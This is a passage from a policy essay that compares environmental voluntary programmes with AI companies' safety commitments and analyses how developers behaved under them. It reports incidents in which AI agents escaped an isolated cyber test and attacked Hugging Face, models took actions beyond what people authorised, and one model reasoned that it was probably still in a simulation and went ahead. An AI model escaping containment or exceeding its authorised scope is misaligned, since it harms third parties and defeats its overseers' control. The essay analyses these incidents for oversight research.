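Members did about 13 percentage points better or slightly worse, depending on the row. These raw figures don't adjust for differences between the groups.

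Bi and Khanna (2012) revisited the dispute in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, which analysed the 17 chemicals from 1988 to 1995. They found that participants' releases fell significantly faster, although the effect was weaker when they defined participation by company instead of by factory. Hoang and colleagues studied about 20,000 factories and weighted releases by toxicity. They estimated that participation cut releases of the targeted chemicals by as much as 66% during the programme and by another 20% to 30% afterwards.

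An effect that large is hard to believe for a programme whose official reward was good publicity. The companies that joined were often the biggest polluters, with the most room to improve, and their pollution may have been following a different trend from the start. The study was also a conference draft. Overall, the evidence suggests that 33/50 may have had some effect, but probably a much smaller one than the EPA's headline figures imply.

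### Did companies neglect what 33/50 left out?

The multitask model predicts that members would neglect chemicals outside the programme if reducing them competed for the same money and engineers. Hoang and colleagues instead found that members cut their releases of 579 other chemicals by as much as 27% during the programme and by up to 60% in later years, which would correspond to a negative *k* in the model.

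This is plausible for some of the methods companies used. The manufacturer Eaton, for example, replaced toxic solvents with less toxic materials and switched from solvent-based paint to powder coating. Changes like these may reduce several pollutants at once. But the estimate for the other chemicals has the same weakness as the one for the 17. If members were already becoming cleaner for their own reasons, their releases of both groups of chemicals would fall faster than other companies' releases, and the programme would deserve little of the credit.

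How members reduced their releases is a better sign of distortion. A factory can avoid creating waste, or it can recycle the waste, burn it for energy or treat it. The EPA preferred prevention and ranked treatment last, but it counted a reduction by any method equally. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) examined about 12,000 plants. During the programme, members became 9% to 35% more likely to use each of the main methods, and the effect was strongest for treatment. After 1995, the extra prevention faded, but members continued to use more recycling, energy recovery and treatment than non-members.

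McGuire and colleagues used differences in when the EPA invited companies to separate the programme's effect from companies' own plans. This is better than comparing members with non-members. But the EPA chose the first 600 companies for their high releases, so the method relies on adjusting properly for how much each company polluted beforehand. McGuire and colleagues also recorded only whether a plant used each type of prevention method, not how much pollution those methods avoided.

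The target still seems to have influenced what kind of work companies chose. An AI developer with a limit on harmful answers could similarly meet it by adding a filter around the model, without changing what the model knows or how it behaves when the filter fails. That may be a good first step, but a commitment that counts only the final answers gives the company no reason to go further.

### The broad design: Responsible Care

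The American chemical industry created Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Companies worried that one firm's accident would damage the reputation of all of them. The trade association therefore made participation a condition of membership. Until 2002 the programme had neither outside certification nor penalties for members that failed to put its codes into practice, according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*

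King and Lenox published the first major study in 2000. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger summarise it, one of its two analyses found that members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members, but did not correct for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. The other compared each plant with itself over time and found no significant effect. That approach removes permanent differences between plants, but its estimate depends only on the few plants whose membership changed. The study's production data were also unreliable. A plant whose output fell by 20% might have reported its production ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

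Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to fix these problems with data on 1,523 companies and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They measured air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity. In the 1990s, this measure fell by 11.8% a year at members of Responsible Care and 2.6% a year at other companies. Members' plants were larger and more polluting to begin with, so the two groups were not comparable and the difference does not show that the programme reduced pollution.

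To correct for this, the researchers predicted which companies would join, partly from conditions at their other plants. For example, local pressure might make Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care would then cost Dow less, but the pressure in New Jersey wouldn't directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Researchers can use such differences to estimate the effect of membership itself.

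They found that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution per employee overall. Compared with statistically similar plants outside the programme, the 95% confidence range for members ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. In several versions of the analysis, members polluted 7% to 9% more. The average plant improved by 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled out more than a year of improvement. The programme significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of participating plants.

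The result is convincing evidence against a large benefit, but the finding that members became worse is less certain. It appeared only in some versions of the analysis, and the number of employees is an imperfect measure of a plant's output. The method also assumes that companies don't share cleaner technology between plants. If Dow used lessons from New Jersey to improve the Louisiana plant, the estimate could be wrong. The researchers found no sign of this in their statistical checks, but such checks cannot prove the assumption.

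The study also measures only one aim of a broad programme. Responsible Care began because of an accident, and a company that spent its money on preventing gas leaks might have become safer without reducing its routine pollution. The pollution register would not show that improvement. Anyone who judges a broad AI commitment by a few benchmark scores could miss improvements in the same way.

Critics have argued that Responsible Care was largely a publicity effort to hold off regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tested a more hopeful theory, that some members would cut pollution even if others did nothing, because they would lose the most if the programme failed and the government stepped in. They found that dirtier plants responded somewhat better than cleaner ones, and that company size made little difference.

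### Adding outside certification

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data end in 2001, just before outside certification began. Their results therefore apply to the version of the programme in which companies assessed themselves, and cannot show whether certification made the programme work. Comparing members before and after the change would help, although researchers would need to separate the effect of certification from that of new pollution rules in the same period.

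ISO 14001 offers a less direct comparison. Like Responsible Care, it covers how a company manages its activities, but outside auditors check that the management system exists. Hoang and colleagues cite two studies, Russo (2002) and Potoski and Prakash (2005), which found that companies reduced their pollution after joining. They also cite evidence that ISO 14001 improves compliance with the law. Prakash co-wrote both the 2005 study and the paper with Hoang, so the paper's citation of that study is not an independent endorsement.

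The contrast with Responsible Care is weak evidence that audits help, because the programmes differ in who runs them, which industries join and what membership costs. Careful companies may also be more willing to pay for an audit. Certification would then help customers and regulators identify those companies, but the contrast would not show that auditing a careless company improves it.

Even a competent audit of a management system has limits. McGuire and colleagues note that outsiders can see whether a company has set up the required system, but not how much pollution it prevents. Under 33/50, outsiders could see the pollution but not whether the methods for reducing it would last. An auditor of an AI company's management system could similarly confirm that the company has a safety committee and a process for reporting incidents without learning whether its models are becoming less dangerous.

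### Which lessons apply to AI

The findings about who joins apply most directly to AI, because AI companies also choose whether to make a promise. Those that do may already be more careful, or may have more to gain from appearing so. If signatories improve faster than other developers, that alone doesn't show that signing caused the improvement, just as the rapid improvement of Responsible Care's members didn't show that joining caused theirs. Negotiators should choose a baseline close to the date of signing, so that companies can't count old work as progress.

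Sanctions matter for AI too, though the environmental evidence does not show how large they need to be. Neither 33/50 nor the early version of Responsible Care had formal penalties, and the case that each worked is weak or disputed. This fits Han and colleagues' prediction that pledge-breakers survive when punishment is ineffective, but it does not test the prediction, because none of these studies compared the same promise with and without a penalty.

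The industries differ most in their data. Researchers could argue about 33/50 for two decades because factories that had promised nothing reported the same chemicals in the same units as participants. AI developers have no such register, and they choose many of the tests they publish and change them between models. AI benchmarks also soon become too easy, which makes results harder to compare over time than kilograms of benzene in 1988 and 1995.

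AI researchers also have far fewer companies to study, and the harms that matter most are rare. If ten developers had a commitment that halved their yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%, and ten similar developers had no such commitment, the expected totals after five years would be 2.5 and 5 incidents respectively. By chance, the group with the commitment would still have at least as many incidents as the other about 22% of the time. A commitment could therefore work very well without anyone being able to show it from incident counts.

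Pollution is also easier to correct. The EPA could let companies experiment for four years and then check the results, because a factory that missed its target could usually reduce its releases later. If thieves steal the weights of a model that can help with a biological attack, the developer cannot undo the theft. For such risks, it makes sense to act on weaker evidence than an environmental economist would accept.

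AI regulators could still copy the register. They could require every frontier developer to report the same few test results and the same kinds of incident, such as an agent entering a system without permission, regardless of its voluntary commitments. They would have to update the tests and check some of the reports, since developers have more room than factories to choose conditions that make their results look good. The register should also cover more than the commitments do. Without mandatory reports on other chemicals, Hoang and colleagues could not have checked whether companies had neglected them.

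## What developers did under their commitments

AI has no equivalent of the public register of toxic chemicals, so researchers have to judge commitments from individual decisions and incidents. A decision counts in favour of a commitment only if the company would probably have acted differently without it. To assess that, researchers need to know what the commitment required, what the company did, and what else could explain the company's actions.

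### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly show that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was far enough below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Under its policy, Anthropic could then release the model only with ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model needed nothing stronger. It released the model with those safeguards.

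This is probably the best evidence that a threshold has changed a frontier developer's behaviour. Anthropic says in its announcement of the 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the old policy made the importance of these safeguards clear to a large and growing organisation and led to faster progress. The company is judging its own policy, but the explanation is plausible because engineers who want to launch a model have a good reason to help finish a filter if the launch depends on it.

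The filters also had a commercial cost, since blocking a student's question about viruses may lose a customer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the company's aggressive biological filtering in reply to a critic, and thezvi accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was costly. In September 2026, Anthropic said its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Either more accurate or looser filters could explain the drop.

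The safeguards could have other explanations. Anthropic had written the requirement itself, and it loosened the part about insiders that same month. OpenAI also took precautions over its models' biological abilities in 2025, so both companies may have acted because they were worried about what their models could do. But OpenAI also had a framework with thresholds, so it is hard to separate the effect of that worry from the effect of the rules.

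Anthropic built the required biological weapons filters, but they had an eleven-month gap on platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk when it wrote its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic has since corrected that report's rating from "very low" to "low". Separately, a few contractors exploited a flaw on the same platforms to use models, including Claude Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

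The threshold probably helped get the filters built, but a test of a model's abilities cannot reveal that a filter is switched off somewhere. Finding such a gap requires an inventory of every place where people use the model and someone to check it.

### OpenAI and the Astra model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had restricted its unreleased Astra model and paused some work on it, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had also encrypted the model's weights and strengthened their protection, and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test its cyber abilities before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*.

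OpenAI declared on September 1 that Astra had reached Critical and began releasing it two days later. It reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. It warned other users that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop their tasks, Axios reported.

In August, OpenAI went further than its framework required, which makes it harder to credit the framework alone.

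The Hugging Face break-in could also explain OpenAI's response. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' role only about two and a half weeks earlier, and although Astra was not involved, the company was under pressure to show that it could control its models. The details of the response suggest both causes. Restricting who can use Astra's hacking abilities fits the cyber threshold, but monitoring agents for signs of misalignment fits the break-in better, because the framework treats misaligned behaviour mainly as a subject for research.

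OpenAI was also in the early stages of preparing to sell shares to the public. That could have made it more cautious, because an attack traced to its product would alarm investors, or more eager to launch a product that brings in revenue.

OpenAI's Critical threshold gave staff a clear reason to stop and add protections. But the company was working out its standard for Critical models while it prepared to release Astra, so outsiders still cannot tell whether those protections met it.

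### Anthropic's research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic confirmed in a November 10 amendment to its stock market filing that it considers its threshold for dramatically faster AI research met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), an article that credits a bot as co-author, quotes the amendment. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

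The filing therefore does not conflict with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. Anthropic says there that it does not consider this particular model to have met the threshold, but calls the assessment uncertain. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, but Techkoll worked only from the article's headline and summary.

The effect of the activation is unclear. The policy requires outside review only for reports on a model that meets the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model does. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Several measures it plans for this stage, such as keeping central records of critical development work, were already goals on its safety roadmap.

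The policy's wording allowed Anthropic to act early because it covers an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one. This is sensible, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. On November 2, Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had noticed a previous significant acceleration only afterwards.

Outside scrutiny may have influenced the decision too. On November 5, five days before the amendment, METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled. Benchmark scores alone had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Ajeya Cotra of METR said it looked as if the threshold had already been crossed, thezvi reports. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking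 that the July models had not crossed it.

Anthropic had invited this scrutiny. According to ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company began working with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. This suggests that the declaration was more than a response to an embarrassing report.

Securities law gave Anthropic another reason to disclose the determination. A company that sells shares can be sued for misleading investors about important risks, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the disclosure even without a safety policy. Zinner found the determination in the filing but no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which fits that explanation. But the definition came from the safety policy. Without it, Anthropic could have warned investors about "rapid progress" without specifying how rapid.

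### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test that was meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's framework did not clearly require safeguards against misalignment during a test, and this gap was an important cause of the incident. But broader coverage would not by itself have kept the agents contained, because the isolation also failed and the company was slow to notice.

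Anthropic's four known cases happened under broader arrangements. Its risk reports examine misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, so the company was at least considering this kind of danger. But Anthropic describes its current policy as "not designed to be comprehensive", and thezvi found it odd that the August report left cyber risks out of its core threat models.

An outside partner ran the cybersecurity evaluations, and the test settings let models reach real systems, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

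Anthropic was right to retreat, because the settings explain only how a model could reach a real system, not why it went ahead. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its planned action would be a real attack if its environment were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic disclosed this in a response quoted by the office of Rep. Casar, who has questioned the company about the incidents. Safe behavior that depends on a model believing its situation is real is a weak safeguard if the model can reason its way out of that belief.

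Anthropic also took months to discover its incidents. According to Casar's letter, it began reviewing transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure. By then an April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January case took even longer to find. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates suggest that OpenAI's disclosure did more to prompt the review than any routine check, but they do not prove that Anthropic's systems would never have caught the incidents.

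| Possible cause | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Important: no clear duty to guard against misalignment during tests | Smaller: the risk reports covered misalignment, though not cyber risk as a core threat |
| Weak safeguard | The isolation did not hold | At least one model went ahead after reasoning that its action might be a real attack |
| Poor execution | OpenAI identified its agents about a week after the attack | The tests were misconfigured, and cases went unnoticed for months |

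Google and Meta have also reported cases since July in which models being tested took unplanned or prohibited actions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Google DeepMind's framework names misalignment as a risk and Meta's now covers loss of control, but naming these risks was evidently not enough to prevent such cases. Developers that have reported no such cases may have had none, or may not have searched their records.

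In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", ai.rud.is reports. This describes the danger more candidly, but it does not fix flaws in a test environment.

### Models held back without a threshold

A company can also hold back a model because of behaviour it has set no threshold for. On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what people had authorised it to do.

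OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no threshold for that failure. A company that looked only at the capabilities it tracked might therefore have released the model, which supports giving reviewers a broad remit. OpenAI also made a fairly large sacrifice by giving up a planned launch in a competitive market.

It is weaker evidence that a commitment caused the decision. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and California was investigating. The company also had a commercial reason to wait, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its permissions. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to a headline on Techkoll, so the decision delayed the product line instead of ending it. It is unclear whether the new version passed the test its predecessor failed.

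Anthropic similarly postponed the general release of some advanced models that month because they had not met its standards for more capable systems, and it limited internal use of another model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. It had also delayed pretraining its next frontier model as part of the same effort to improve its safeguards, though smaller research projects went ahead.

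Some of the resulting work is concrete. Amodei said Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. But Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved people to this work from teams that train and run its models, where a developer would normally want to keep them.

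Nothing in Anthropic's policy clearly required the slowdown, and Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted it. He presents the steps as showing that the company believes in the legislation he proposes, so the slowdown had a political purpose as well as a technical one. Anthropic may also gain from being seen to act responsibly. Amodei writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why.

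Anthropic was also under public pressure. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Nobel laureates and technology executives had signed a statement saying "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". But Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, before both the protest and the statement.

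The commercial cost of the slowdown is difficult to estimate. Anthropic had announced two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, so it had new products to sell while it held others back. Its shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, although other factors may have moved the price. A six-week delay is still meaningful if, as Amodei says, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

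Both companies were able to respond to problems that no threshold covered, but neither had published the standard its model failed. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, outsiders could not have pointed to a broken promise and might never have known about the test.

### Late and missing safety reports

Companies have also missed promises that only required them to publish a document. In signing the Seoul commitments, xAI had promised public transparency about how it was managing severe risks. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, and published one about six weeks later, on the day it finished its safety framework. Its draft framework from February applied only to future models, and it is unclear whether those included Grok 4.

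Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Under the White House commitments, Google had promised to publish reports on all new significant public releases. The company argued that the early version was experimental. That distinction makes little difference to safety if anyone can use the model, but the commitment included no deadline and no rule on whether experimental releases counted.

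The delays matter because a safety report is most useful while people are deciding whether to use the model. Critics can do little with test results published after millions of people have started using it. Neither delay shows that the model was dangerous or that the company had skipped its tests, and Google said it had tested Gemini before release.

Competition probably explains the timing better than any doubt about what the companies had promised. Companies gain customers from a launch, but a report mainly exposes them to scrutiny. Public criticism may have led them to eventually publish the missing documents, so their publication is not clear evidence that the commitments worked.

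The website gentic.news makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, on weaker evidence. It alleges that Anthropic gave outsiders access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks before publishing a discussion of the model's risks in April 2026. Anthropic's policy required that discussion when the company "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, so Anthropic was late only if access for selected outsiders counts as public deployment. A better rule would require the discussion when anyone outside the company first uses the model.

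California's SB 53 now makes transparency reports mandatory, which removes some of this room for argument. If the law works as intended, researchers will find fewer missing reports, but they would have to credit the law for that rather than the earlier voluntary commitments.

### The episodes by design

The table sorts the main episodes by the part of a commitment that applied. Some companies appear under more than one design because their policies combine several.

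| Design | Episode | What the commitment required | What the company did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold tied to safeguards | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards unless the model was far enough below the threshold | Released it with the safeguards, which later proved incomplete in places | Shared worry about biological risks |
| Capability threshold tied to safeguards | Astra, August to September 2026 | A halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified safeguards | Paused non-compliant work, then restricted the release | The Hugging Face break-in |
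| Threshold inside a broad policy | Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026 | Disclosure and outside review in some cases; delay only in certain competitive situations | Declared the threshold met | METR's findings and securities law |
| Short list of tracked risks | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | No clear duty to guard against misalignment during tests | Failed to contain its agents, then widened monitoring | The isolation might have failed under any framework |
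| Broad risk reports | Break-ins by Anthropic's models, 2026 | An argument that risks were low, with evidence | Missed the cases for months, then searched its records | The partner's test settings and OpenAI's disclosure |
| Broad judgement without a threshold | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No specific response to the failed test | Reportedly shelved the release | Public pressure and customers' needs |
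| Broad judgement without a threshold | Anthropic's postponed releases, November 2026 | No clear duty to wait | Postponed releases and limited internal use | Public pressure and political aims |
| Promise to publish | Grok 4, July 2025 | Public transparency, with no fixed date | Published a model card about six weeks late | Competition over launch dates |
| Promise to publish | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A report for each significant public release | Published a short card about three weeks late | Competition and an unclear exception for experiments |

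### Why the episodes cannot rank the designs

The table may make thresholds look more effective than they are. Both models that prompted action under thresholds received extra safeguards, but a company that crosses a threshold and does nothing may never disclose it. Cases in which a threshold worked are also much easier to find than cases in which a company chose a lenient test and recorded no crossing.

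The number of companies is also very small, and seven of the nine episodes come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose there were six developers, three with narrow commitments and three with broad ones, and the three narrow ones turned out to be the safest. If the designs made no difference, this result would still occur by chance 1 time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. With four companies, two of each kind, it would occur 1 time in 6. Even these odds assume that the designs were assigned at random.

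Each developer chooses its own commitments, and the choice reflects how careful it is, what it sells and how close it is to dangerous capabilities. This makes it hard to isolate the commitments' effect by comparing developers. Comparing a company with its own past is also unreliable. Anthropic's known break-ins came to light after it replaced its stricter policy in February 2026, but one of them dates from January, and its models had become much better at acting on their own by then. Someone who simply compared the periods before and after the change might blame the new policy for incidents that the 2025 models could not have caused.

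The narrow and comprehensive designs have also become mixed. Anthropic has thresholds inside a broad policy, while OpenAI has added reviews and monitoring to a short list. When such a company acts well, either part of its design could be the reason. OpenAI's disclosure in July also led Anthropic to search its own transcripts, so treating the two companies as separate experiments would miss that influence.

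The most difficult problem is that companies supply most of the evidence, so a developer that misses most of its incidents can look safer than one that has fewer but detects most of them. If one developer had 10 serious incidents and detected 80% of them, while another had 20 and detected 20%, and both published all they detected, the public would see 8 incidents at the first company and 4 at the second.

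Outside reviewers have reduced this problem but not removed it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). GovAI finds that Anthropic's risk reports and roadmap improve transparency but rely largely on self-reporting.

The Hugging Face break-in still shows that a short list can leave out an important risk, and the contractor platforms show that a company can build a required safeguard without applying it everywhere. A single case can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens or whether another design would have prevented it.

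### A study that could compare them

Researchers could learn more by testing commitment designs within companies, on teams that do similar work. They would randomly assign each team to one of four sets of rules: narrow and precise, narrow and loose, broad and precise, or broad and loose. All teams would keep the same minimum protections, so that the experiment never required anyone to run a dangerous model without safeguards.

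Serious incidents are too rare to serve as the main outcome, so outside evaluators could plant harmless faults in a test system, such as a disabled alarm or a missing record, and measure how many each team found and how quickly. The faults should include both risks named in the narrow rules and risks the rules leave out. If teams with narrow rules found more of the faults the rules covered but fewer of the rest, that would be direct evidence of the neglect Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

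This experiment would be feasible at a moderate size. If teams found half of the faults under one design and 70% under the other, researchers would need roughly 90 faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate. They could use the same 180 or so faults to compare broad rules with narrow ones and precise rules with loose ones, provided that the two effects do not depend heavily on each other. They would need more faults if one careless engineer caused a team to miss several at once, and they would want teams from several companies.

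Such a study would not show whether a chief executive would delay a profitable launch. To find out, an embedded evaluator could ask the product team, before any safety test, to record its planned launch date, the commercial reasons for that date and the safeguards it intended to use. The evaluator would keep the record sealed and later compare it with what happened. If the launch was delayed after a failed test but the team's commercial reasons had not changed, researchers would have much better evidence of the test's influence than a company's later explanation provides.
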